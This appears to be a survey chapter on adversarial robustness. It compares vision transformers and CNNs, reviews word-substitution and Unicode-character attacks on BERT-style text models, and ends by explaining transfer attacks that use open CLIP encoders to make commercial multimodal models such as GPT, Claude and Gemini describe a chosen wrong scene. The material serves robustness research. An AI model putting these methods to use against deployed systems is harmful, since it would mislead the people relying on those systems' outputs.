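Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argued that earlier comparisons were unfair. Some compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, with a ViT-B, with 86 million, and the networks were trained on different data for different lengths of time. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The two were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, at 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, the ResNet's accuracy fell to 17.8% and the transformer's to 22.1%. With a budget of 4/255,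 both fell to 0%.

The transformer's lead was thus about four points, compared with more than 25 between most of the plain transformers and the ResNets in the table. The two studies used the same attack and budget, and DeiT-S is the one architecture they share. It kept 22.1% after the 100-epoch training and 43.1% in the public version, whose makers had used a different recipe and also trained it to imitate a CNN. Training therefore changed its result by about 21 points, five times the gap between the two architectures in the matched comparison.

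A comparison of ViT-B/16 and ViT-SAM-B/16 supports the same conclusion. They have the same architecture, but the second was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Although ViT-SAM-B/16 was trained only on ImageNet images, it kept 59.8% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.001, compared with 39.8% for ViT-B/16.

Studies disagree about the effect of pretraining. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs and ResNets of several sizes, trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or about 300 million images, under attacks with a budget of 1/255. Larger pretraining sets and larger networks generally made both families more robust. Shao and colleagues found no such benefit from pretraining among CNNs, since the ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images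 was less robust than the one without pretraining. The two studies also used different pretraining methods, so the number of images may not be what matters. Network size had no consistent effect across the two studies either, since Shao and colleagues found ViT-S/16 more robust than the larger ViT-B/16.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that whether transformers or ResNets were more robust depended on both the training data and the attack. Among networks trained only on the 1.3 million ImageNet images, transformers were more robust than ResNets of the same size, especially under PGD. With 12.8 million training images, ResNets were more robust to the fast gradient sign method and transformers were more robust to PGD. The PGD attack was weak. It took eight steps of one eighth of a level, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the one-level limit only if all eight steps went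 in the same direction.

Shao and colleagues argued against training every network in the same way, because one training recipe may suit some architectures better than others. They preferred public models, each tuned by its own designers. This gives each architecture a fair chance to be accurate, but the designers did not tune for robustness to attacks, so differences in robustness may come from the training recipe rather than the architecture.

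### One activation function

The recipes mattered even more once the networks were trained to resist attacks. Bai and colleagues used adversarial training on both networks with a budget of 4/255. The transformer seemed far better until they replaced the ResNet's ReLU, the usual choice in CNNs, with GELU. Transformers use GELU, which is similar to ReLU but lacks its sharp corner at zero.

| Network after adversarial training | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
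|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The new function eliminated the gap. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the function's smoothness, following earlier work that found the corner in ReLU weakens adversarial training.

The rest of the training could not be made identical. DeiT-S relies on strong data augmentation, which distorts or blends the training pictures, but its training failed when this was combined with adversarial examples, leaving it with only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. With the usual CNN recipe, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy under the 100-step attack. The ResNet failed to train with the transformer's optimiser and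 became unstable with its augmentation. Shao and colleagues were therefore right that a single recipe can favour one side, but the two networks were equally robust in the final comparison, where each had a recipe that worked for it.

This result covers one pair of networks attacked at the budget used in their training. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) examined how well robustness carries over to several kinds of attack and found that transformers often did better, while CNNs tended to overfit to particular attacks. One of the successful models, CoAtNet, combines attention with convolution, so the advantage may not require a pure transformer.

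Shao and colleagues also compared the networks' provable robustness. Their method classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, which guarantees with high probability that the label stays the same within a certain ℓ2 distance. At a distance of 0.5, it certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet-50. Neither network had been trained to handle noise, so a separate denoising network cleaned each copy first. After denoising, the transformer classified 64.8% of noisy images correctly and the ResNet 47.8%. This 17-point difference could account for the transformer's entire lead in certified images.

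### Fine and coarse patterns

The two families may still be sensitive to different patterns. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. Shao and colleagues made a perturbation for each network with PGD, split it into such patterns with a discrete cosine transform, and kept only the coarsest or the finest ones. The attacked image is then

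x′ = x + T⁻¹( M · T(δ) )

where T is the transform and M is a mask that keeps some patterns and deletes the rest. The table shows accuracy when δ had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. The complete perturbation reduced all six networks to below 2%.

| Network | Unaltered | Coarse part only | Fine part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B/16 behind a ResNet | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
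| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% |

Fine patterns alone defeated the CNNs, whereas the plain transformers kept a third to a half of their labels. The third and fourth rows are transformers with an added front end that picks up edges and other local detail. In the third row, a ResNet processes the picture first, and in the fourth, T2T-ViT, the first layers repeatedly merge neighbouring tokens. Both were more accurate than ViT-B/16 on unaltered images but far more sensitive to fine patterns. Shao and colleagues suggest that fine detail helps these networks classify but is easy to disturb, much like the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues described.

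The coarse part did the most damage to ViT-L/16, whose accuracy fell by 29 points, compared with 6 for ConvNeXt-S. Comparing the coarse and fine columns for a single network is less informative, because the coarse filter keeps about 2% of the patterns and the fine filter about 73%. The experiment also filters a finished perturbation instead of searching for the best coarse or fine one. It therefore shows which part of an ordinary PGD perturbation does the damage, but a search restricted to fine patterns might also defeat transformers.

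Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that PGD perturbations made for transformers line up with patch borders, while those made for ResNets are less spatially ordered. They suggest that the large linear patch embedding coordinates the gradient over a wider area. When they rotated and shifted images instead, transformers with 16-pixel patches were as robust as ResNets of similar size, but those with 32-pixel patches were less robust.

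### Weak transfer between the families

If transformers and CNNs rely on different patterns, a perturbation made for one should often fail on the other. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on images that both networks in a pair classified correctly, and recorded the highest success rate among three attacks. Perturbations made for a Big Transfer ResNet-50 caused the transformer ViT-L/16 to misclassify 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 11.8% of ImageNet images. Perturbations made for ViT-L/16 caused the ResNet-50 to misclassify 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 34.3% of ImageNet images.

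At a budget of 1/255, Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw almost no transfer either way. Perturbations made for a ResNet-101 lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 0.4 points, and those made for ViT-B/16 lowered the ResNet's by 2.5 points. Larger perturbations generally transfer better, so the difference in budgets, a factor of 8 or more, probably explains most of the gap between the two studies. In both studies, perturbations made for the transformer transferred better than those made for the CNN. Shao and colleagues saw the same imbalance with the fast gradient sign method. They conjecture that fine patterns are specific to individual models, so an attack on a transformer has to use other patterns, which more networks share.

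Transfer depends on more than architecture. On ImageNet, perturbations transferred between two Big Transfer models of different sizes only 25% to 28% of the time, less often than from ViT-L/16 to one of them.

Adversarial examples transfer poorly between transformers and convolutional networks, so Mahmood and colleagues combined a transformer with a Big Transfer model, which is convolutional, as a defence. An attacker without the weights found it hard to fool both at once, and combining the networks didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images. But an attacker with both networks' weights could blend their gradients, using the transformer's attention weights as a guide, to find a perturbation that fooled both.

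### Visible patches

Some attacks limit the area of the change instead of its strength. They can alter a small part of the picture by any amount, which leaves a visible block of noise. These attacks don't measure how a network handles imperceptible changes, but they do test a feature particular to transformers, because a block can cover exactly one token.

Training again explained the difference in one of these comparisons. Bai and colleagues pasted up to four textured patches over at most 10% of each picture. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but only DeiT-S had been trained on partly covered pictures. When the researchers trained the ResNet with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, its accuracy under attack rose to 49.1%. Adding random distortions to the training pictures raised it further to 52.4%.

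In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed an attack specifically for transformers. It chooses the patch that receives the most attention from other tokens in the fifth layer, then changes its pixels to raise both the classification loss and the attention to that patch. For CNNs, it chooses the patch with the largest gradient. Attacking one patch left DeiT-S with 6.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 24.0% on 2,500 ImageNet images. The largest models tested, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, had nearly the same accuracy, at 22.1% and 22.6%, although DeiT-B fell to 19.0% when the attack also tried to raise attention to the patch.

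Fu and colleagues then varied which pixels the attack could change. In the next table, the attack always changes 0.5% of the pixels, about as many as one patch contains, and can change each by any amount.

| Patches the pixels may fall in | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| All 196 | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The transformer is easier to fool than the ResNet when an attack makes a strong, visible change to one patch, but harder to fool when the change is spread out or when a single-patch change is too small to see. When the attack could change one patch by at most 8/255, the transformer DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At 128/255, DeiT-S kept 14.5% and ResNet-50 kept 24.6%.

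### Why ordinary attacks barely use attention

Standard attacks may underestimate how much an attacker can do to attention. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, in *Give Me Your Attention*, start from the product rule. If A is the table of attention weights and V the values, a small change to the input changes the output by

dA · V + A · dV

The first term comes from changes in the attention weights, and the second from changes in the content that tokens pass on. In trained vision transformers, the first was typically about a twentieth of the second or less. A gradient-based attack therefore works almost as if the attention weights were fixed.

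The softmax causes this because an attention weight P changes with its own score at the rate P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but 0.001 when P is 0.999. When a layer puts nearly all its attention on one token, as in the flat region of the three-token example, the attacker has almost no gradient to follow, even if a larger change in the scores would move all that attention elsewhere.

Lovisotto and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the attention scores before softmax. Their attack raises the usual classification loss along with the average score between every token's query and the attacked patch's key, across all heads and layers. Another version focuses on the query of the class token, which the network uses to compute its label.

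The attack placed a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and optimised it for 250 steps. ViT-B had 85.0% accuracy on the unaltered pictures. The ordinary loss reduced this to 13.5%, and adding the class-token term reduced it to 2.6%. Part of the improvement can also come from a better optimiser. When PGD was given momentum, so that each step also continued in the direction of earlier ones, the ordinary loss alone reduced accuracy to 3.1%, and adding the attention term reduced it to 0.1%. DeiT-B was harder to fool, with 13.1% accuracy under the strongest version of the attack.

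A ResNet-50 kept 49.0% accuracy under the ordinary loss with momentum, 46 points more than ViT-B. This gap doesn't depend on the attention term, but it may depend on the patch being in the corner, far from the object. That distance affects attention less than it affects a CNN's local filters. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a patch in the centre could hurt a CNN more. The results of Fu and colleagues suggest the same, since their ResNet-50 fell to 24.0% when the attacker could choose where to put the patch.

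### Attention in object detectors

An object detector locates each object as well as identifying it. In the Detection Transformer (DETR), a CNN called the backbone first turns the picture into a grid of tokens. Transformer layers called the encoder then exchange information between these tokens, and a decoder uses the result to produce labelled boxes. Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when detectors put correct labels on accurately placed boxes.

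Lovisotto and colleagues aimed a visible patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the picture, at the first encoder layer of DETR. On 100 pictures, DETR's score with a 101-layer backbone fell from 54.4 to 2.1. A patch made with the ordinary loss lowered it only to 31.8. The scoring ignored boxes that mostly overlapped the patch, so the attack was suppressing detections of objects elsewhere in the picture.

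Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues did much the same without a patch in *Corrupting Attention* (August 2026). They allowed every colour value to change by up to 8/255 and ran ten steps of PGD. The attack targets the detector's attention scores rather than its output. It records the scores of the tokens inside detected objects, chooses false scores to replace them, and searches for a perturbation that brings the real scores as close as possible to the false ones. Four kinds of false scores all worked on DETR with a 50-layer backbone, which scored 42.1 on the 5,000 unaltered pictures.

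| False scores | mAP after the attack |
|---|---|
| All equal | 0.97 |
| Order reversed | 1.28 |
| Peak moved to the least-attended token | 2.48 |
| Shuffled at random | 2.58 |
| None (random noise of the same budget) | 39.9 |

The strongest earlier attack at this budget and number of steps, which uses the detection loss, had reached 4.1. Using scores before softmax mattered here too. When Jayasundara and colleagues targeted the attention weights themselves, the attack with equal attention reached only 7.96, which supports the diagnosis by Lovisotto and colleagues.

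The method also worked on DINO, a later detector in which each token attends to a few chosen points instead of the whole grid. With a Swin-L backbone, DINO's score fell from 56.8 to 1.44. The method's advantage over the earlier attack varied widely between models. For a detector with over a billion parameters, the new attack lowered the score to 11.56 and the old one to 12.2, and for another detector the old attack was very slightly better.

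Jayasundara and colleagues, motivated partly by the theorem that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself, but their experiments don't establish that. The encoder receives only the tokens that the backbone produces, so a perturbation can change the attention scores only by changing those tokens. The altered tokens also change the values that attention passes on, which might ruin detection even if the attention weights stayed the same. Perturbations made for DETR lowered DINO's score from 49.2 to 12.2, which hints at this because the two models compute attention differently but both versions used a 50-layer ResNet backbone. Restoring the original attention weights while keeping the altered tokens could separate the two effects. The study included no purely convolutional detector, so it doesn't show that transformers are easier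 to attack than CNNs in this task.

### Where a robust transformer differs from an ordinary one

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two transformers that differ only in training. Both are versions of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it with written descriptions. One is the ordinary model. The other, FARE, is a robust version that other researchers made by training CLIP further on adversarial examples (adversarial fine-tuning). Nie and colleagues replaced the parts of the ordinary model one at a time, from the input onwards, with the corresponding parts of FARE.

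On Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects, ordinary CLIP had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Replacing only the patch embedding, the first operation on the image, raised this to 55.0%. Also replacing the second operation, the attention step of the first block, raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the many later layers added little.

The patch embedding has no threshold for small changes, but it can give little weight to certain patterns. Nie and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened its response to coarse patterns and weakened its response to fine ones, so the embedding partly blurs the image. This agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that networks less sensitive to fine patterns are harder to fool, and the two models that Nie and colleagues compared have the same architecture.

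Nie and colleagues compared the first attention block's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random pictures, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average was 0.37 in ordinary CLIP and 0.95 in the robust version, so the robust block responds in nearly the same way to every picture. Much of its attention goes to bright, empty background. Nie and colleagues suggest that nearly white areas absorb small perturbations. A simpler explanation may be enough, which is that a block whose output barely depends on the picture can't amplify a change to it. The perturbation still reaches later layers because the block adds its output to vectors that already carry it, but shifted attention no longer adds to its effect.

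On ImageNet, the source of the fine-tuning images, replacing the early layers raised robust accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs not used in fine-tuning, both kinds of accuracy gradually fell as more layers were replaced. The deeper layers seem to have adapted too closely to ImageNet.

Nie and colleagues therefore left all of CLIP's weights unchanged and imitated the two early effects directly, by blurring the input slightly and adding a fixed signal to the first block. They could learn this signal from 2,000 images, whereas FARE used 1.28 million. Averaged over 16 classification datasets, the modified model was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than FARE on unaltered images and 4.4 points more accurate under attack.

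## Small changes to text

An image attack can change thousands of colour values in a photograph, each by one step out of 255. Text can't be changed so finely, because the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and a reader can usually see it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, so an attack on text needs some other definition of a small change.

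A small edit can also change the right answer. Replacing "summer's day" with "winter's day" in Shakespeare's line changes only one word, but it changes the meaning. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence to Sequence Models* (2019) argues that when an attack on a machine translation system changes the translation, this reveals a fault only if the translation should have stayed the same. Even an edit that keeps the meaning can change the right answer. "Wherefore" means "why", but swapping them changes the correct label if the task is to tell Early Modern English from modern English.

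Researchers have used three substitutes for a small norm: moving a word's embedding a short distance, replacing words with near-synonyms, and changing characters in ways that don't show on a screen. Moving an embedding suits mathematical analysis, but the new point may not correspond to any word. Near-synonyms produce real text, but its meaning may shift. Hidden character changes test the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces, as much as they test the network.

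### From one letter to a different label

Morris and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, then changed one of its labels by adding a single letter. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative, but when they changed "film" to "films", it labelled the sentence as positive.

"Film" and "films" differ by one letter but have different embeddings, so the third word's vector jumps from one to the other, even if training placed them close together. As with an altered image patch, attention spreads the change to the other words, and later layers carry it forward until the score for "positive" exceeds the score for "negative".

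### A ball around an embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers, so we can define a ball of radius ε around it, as we would around an image. If the model's label stays the same throughout the ball, any word whose embedding lies inside can replace the original without changing the label. Many proofs of robustness for text cover such balls. However, a small ball may contain no other word, and the distance between ordinary embeddings doesn't reliably measure difference in meaning. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close, and a ball large enough to include a word's synonyms may also include its opposite.

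Early attacks on text applied the fast gradient sign method to embeddings. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* that the perturbed vectors were difficult to turn back into words.

Hsieh and colleagues also used embeddings to argue that self-attention limits the damage from one altered word. Let xᵢ be the vector of word i. Its attention score against word j is

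sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. If word j's vector changes by Δ, the score of any other word i against it changes by xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ. Suppose the word vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in d dimensions. Most of them are then nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, and the average size of the change is at most

‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ ‖Δ‖ / √d

With d = 768, this is less than 4% of the largest change the matrices allow. In a simple recurrent network, which reads words in order and updates a running summary, changing a word alters the summary at every later position.

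The theorem gives only a weak guarantee. Replacing a word changes its embedding a lot, since two unrelated vectors of length 1 are about 1.4 apart. By the same reasoning, the original scores are at most about ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√d in size on average, so the bound allows a swap to change a typical score by more than its own size. The theorem also doesn't cover the changed word's own query, which affects all of that word's scores, or its value, which attention passes on to other words. Finally, it assumes that embeddings point in random directions, which real embeddings don't.

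### One changed word in two kinds of network

Hsieh and colleagues provided better evidence by comparing BERT with an LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network. One task was to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other, MultiNLI, was to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, they chose 100 test examples that all the models classified correctly, then tried to change each predicted label by replacing one word. They also attacked a three-layer BERT without pretraining on the Yelp task.

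The table shows the share of labels that each attack changed. The attack in the last row finds the word whose removal most affects the prediction, then looks for a replacement that flips the label while changing the model's representation of the sentence as little as possible.

| Choice of word | LSTM, Yelp | BERT, Yelp | Small BERT, Yelp | LSTM, MultiNLI | BERT, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
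| Random word, random replacement | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Synonym from a list | 27% | 6% | 15% | 63% | 56% |
| Word with the most attention | 62% | 17% | 35% | 78% | 54% |
| Most influential word, closest sentence | 78% | 50% | 53% | 95% | 75% |

BERT did better than the LSTM in every row. The small BERT had no pretraining and still did better than the LSTM on Yelp in these tests, which suggests that pretraining does not fully explain BERT's advantage. But when the attack replaced the word with the least attention, it fooled the small BERT 32% of the time and the LSTM only 16%.

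The replacement words were often poor substitutes for the originals. To flip the label of "I truly enjoyed my visit here", the attack in the last row changed "my" to "cello" for the LSTM and "enjoyed" to "jammed" for BERT. When Hsieh and colleagues asked people to label the altered Yelp reviews, the people's answers matched the original label 68.8% of the time for reviews that fooled BERT and 52.1% for those that fooled the LSTM. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%.

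These figures weaken the comparison. If we count an attack as successful only to the extent that people kept the original label, the LSTM's 78% falls to about 41% and BERT's 50% to about 34%. The gap shrinks from 28 points to about 6, which is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 100 reviews.

The researchers also compared an LSTM with a transformer on English-to-German translation. They changed up to three words to force a chosen German word into the output, which worked on 27.5% of sentences for the LSTM and 10.5% for the transformer. In a separate test, one common typo per sentence lowered the LSTM's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 25.1 to 13.4, and the transformer's from 34.9 to 26.0. The researchers trained the LSTM themselves but used a publicly available transformer, so the difference in training may account for part of these gaps.

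### Several near-synonyms

TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, changes several words and tries harder to keep the meaning. It needs the model's probabilities but not its weights. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the probability of the correct label falls:

importance of word w = P(correct label, full text) − P(correct label, text without w)

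If the deletion also changes the label, the formula adds the rise in the new label's probability. TextFooler then tries to replace the words in order from most to least important, skipping very common ones such as "the". For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms using embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms close together and opposites far apart. It keeps the candidates that are the same part of speech as the original word and leave the whole text similar enough, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model. If any of them change the label, it uses the label-changing one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise, it uses the one that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

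Testing every combination of word replacements is impossible for most texts. A 20-word sentence with 50 alternatives for each word has about 10³⁴ versions. But only 1,000 of these replace a single word, and a computer can test them all to determine whether any one replacement from the list flips the label. Trying every allowed change is therefore sometimes practical for text, unlike for images.

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 test examples from each of seven datasets. SNLI is an older dataset for the same task as MultiNLI.

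| Dataset | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, one sentence) | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG's News (topics) | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Fake news | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
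| SNLI | 8 words | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| MultiNLI | 11 words | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

TextFooler changed about three in every 20 words of the one-sentence film reviews. Which words it changed mattered a lot, much as the direction of a perturbation matters in images. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on these reviews fell only to 68.3%.

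A convolutional network and an LSTM did slightly worse than BERT on the same reviews, at 2.8% and 3.1%. Adversarial texts transferred poorly to BERT on IMDB, where it correctly classified 90.2% of those made for the convolutional network, almost the same as its accuracy on unaltered reviews. Transfer was stronger on SNLI, where texts made for two other networks reduced BERT's accuracy to 67.7% and 59.3%.

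Adding adversarial texts to the training data helped little. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on the one-sentence reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues repeated the test on the reviews and found no significant change.

### What readers make of the altered texts

These results count as errors only if the original label is still right. Jin and colleagues asked two native speakers per task to label a mixture of original and altered sentences. Their labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for SNLI, where a loose synonym is more likely to change the correct label. For example, if "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running", it no longer follows from a sentence about a kid running in a red hat.

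Morris and colleagues asked people more directly to rate whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits scored 3.28 on average, below 4 ("agree"). In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, and a person might well do the same. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more mistakes in the altered text than in the original.

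They then tightened the limits on the attack. Replacement words had to be much closer in meaning to the originals, the whole text had to stay closer to the original text, and the edits could not add any mistakes that the grammar checker detected. They set the similarity thresholds by asking people which edits kept the meaning. The table shows how often the attack fooled BERT under the old and new limits.

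| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning score, original | Meaning score, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not measured | not measured |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not measured | not measured |

Most of the drop came from the limit on single words. Removing that limit raised success back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker made almost no difference. The low rates were not mainly due to a weak search, since a genetic algorithm that queried the model about 160 times as often raised success on MR only from 10.6% to 12.0%. Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve both meaning and grammar.

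That conclusion depends on how well the thresholds separate good edits from bad. A strict threshold also rejects valid synonyms that the embeddings place too far apart, and the attack doesn't include rewording whole sentences. The low success rates are therefore a lower bound, and a better measure of meaning might reveal more failures.

A larger survey helps to reconcile the two studies. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. The altered reviews had all fooled a smaller version of BERT. People correctly labelled 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. The paper emphasises the 28% of altered reviews that people put in a different class, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of that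 28%.

Readers correctly labelled 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, not significantly fewer than of the originals, but only 55.4% of those altered by two other attacks, BAE and CLARE. BAE and CLARE take replacement words from a language model that fills in blanks, and a word that fits a blank may not mean the same as the one it replaces. For example, "great" and "terrible" both fit in many reviews.

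TextFooler often changes a review's exact meaning, as Morris and colleagues found, but it usually preserves whether the review is positive or negative, so BERT's changed labels are mostly real errors. However, people often notice the changes to the text. Across all nine attacks, participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues identified 60.3% of the altered reviews as changed by a computer.

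### Characters that look the same

Hidden changes to characters come closest to an invisible perturbation of an image. Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns one to every character. A screen can show the same thing for different sequences of numbers. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this to build attacks that leave the displayed text unchanged. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which applies such attacks to source code given to GPT models, describes four kinds:

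- A homoglyph looks the same as another character. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are different characters in Unicode.
- An invisible character takes up no visible space. One example keeps two neighbouring letters from joining.
- A backspace character removes the character before it from the display but leaves both in the stored text.
- A direction control makes the screen show characters in a different order from the one in which they are stored.

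If we replace the "i" in "film" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, a reader still sees "Skip the film", but the tokeniser no longer finds the vocabulary entry for "film". *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used such changes to attack systems that check claims against evidence. It reports that the model then receives either a marker for an unknown word or the wrong word fragments in place of the original word. The attack searches for the characters whose replacement most lowers the correct label's score, within a limit on the number of changes. It often changed names and main verbs, the words on which the claim depended.

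Boucher and colleagues report that three such changes are enough to make most of the models they tested useless. Their attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and on models published by Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, and required no assumptions about how a model worked internally. Criminals had already used the idea against ordinary software. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put zero-width characters inside malicious links to get them past Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

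This kind of attack works only if the hidden characters survive delivery. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this for spam text messages. Invisible characters and homoglyphs both arrived intact over SMS and its newer replacement, RCS, and the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

These failures have more to do with text encoding than with attention. Whatever its architecture, a network can't recognise a word that the tokeniser has replaced with something else. The remedy is also more direct than for images, because a program can remove or replace suspicious characters before the text reaches the model, and Boucher and colleagues recommend that operators do so. The program can't delete all such characters, though, because Persian uses one of the invisible characters in normal spelling, and Russian text contains many letters that resemble Latin ones.

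### Typos, rewording and newer models

Readers notice visible misspellings but usually still understand the word. These misspellings can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that reads letter by letter. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) reduced a character-based convolutional network to the accuracy of random guessing by changing only five characters. Dyrmishi and colleagues left such attacks out of their survey because people spot them easily and a spelling checker can often reverse them.

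Most of the success rates above describe models from 2019 and 2020 that were trained on one dataset to choose between two, three or four labels. We can't infer from them how often a current language model would give a wrong answer after the same edits. Current models were trained on far more text, including text with typos, and they can use the rest of a passage to work out a damaged word.

Many of them also split text differently, using tokenisers that can represent any character as a short sequence of bytes. A Cyrillic letter inside "film" therefore no longer produces an unknown-word marker. The bytes identify the letter, but the model receives an unfamiliar series of fragments instead of one common token. To read the word correctly, it must have learned that the two mean the same.

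Transformers are still sensitive to wording. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer reliability, describes them as potentially "highly brittle under small perturbations" and cites evidence that large language models respond very differently to variations of the same prompt. This variation is not always an error, because some questions have several good answers. The problem is clearest on tasks with one correct answer, such as arithmetic or classification, where two prompts with the same meaning should give the same result.

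## Perturbed images given to commercial AI systems

Commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini accept photographs as well as text. Their makers keep the weights secret, so an attacker has to compute a perturbation on another model and rely on transfer. In 2026, several research groups used this method to try to make commercial models describe one particular wrong scene, and the best attacks succeeded with most images. The early experiments gave little reason to expect this, because the smallest perturbations seldom fooled a network trained on other data. Those experiments counted any wrong label as a success, which should be easier to achieve than a particular wrong description.

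### Why an open image encoder can stand in for a secret one

In a typical multimodal language model, an image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the picture into vectors, and a language model processes these together with the words of the question. The language model gets all its information about the picture from the vectors, so an attacker who changes them can change the answer without attacking the language model itself.

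CLIP, whose weights are public, contains an encoder of this kind. Its training on captioned pictures places images with similar meanings close together. To attack a photograph x, the attacker picks a target picture t that shows something else and looks for a small perturbation that makes the encoder E give both nearly the same vector:

maximise similarity( E(x + δ), E(t) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This needs only the open encoder's weights. The attacker then gives the altered photograph to the commercial model and sees whether it describes t.

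Whether it does depends on how closely the secret encoder G resembles E. Suppose we could calculate G's vector for any picture from E's, with an error of at most e, using a function that magnifies distances by at most L. Then

‖G(x + δ) − G(t)‖ ≤ L · ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖ + 2e

If e is small, two pictures that are close together for E are also close together for G. A small e is plausible for ordinary photographs, because both encoders learned from large collections of pictures and probably rely on many of the same non-robust features. But e must also be small for the altered photograph, and the search may find a picture that misleads only E, as Nakkiran's was designed to do. Attackers therefore often use several open encoders at once, because a perturbation that misleads all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one.

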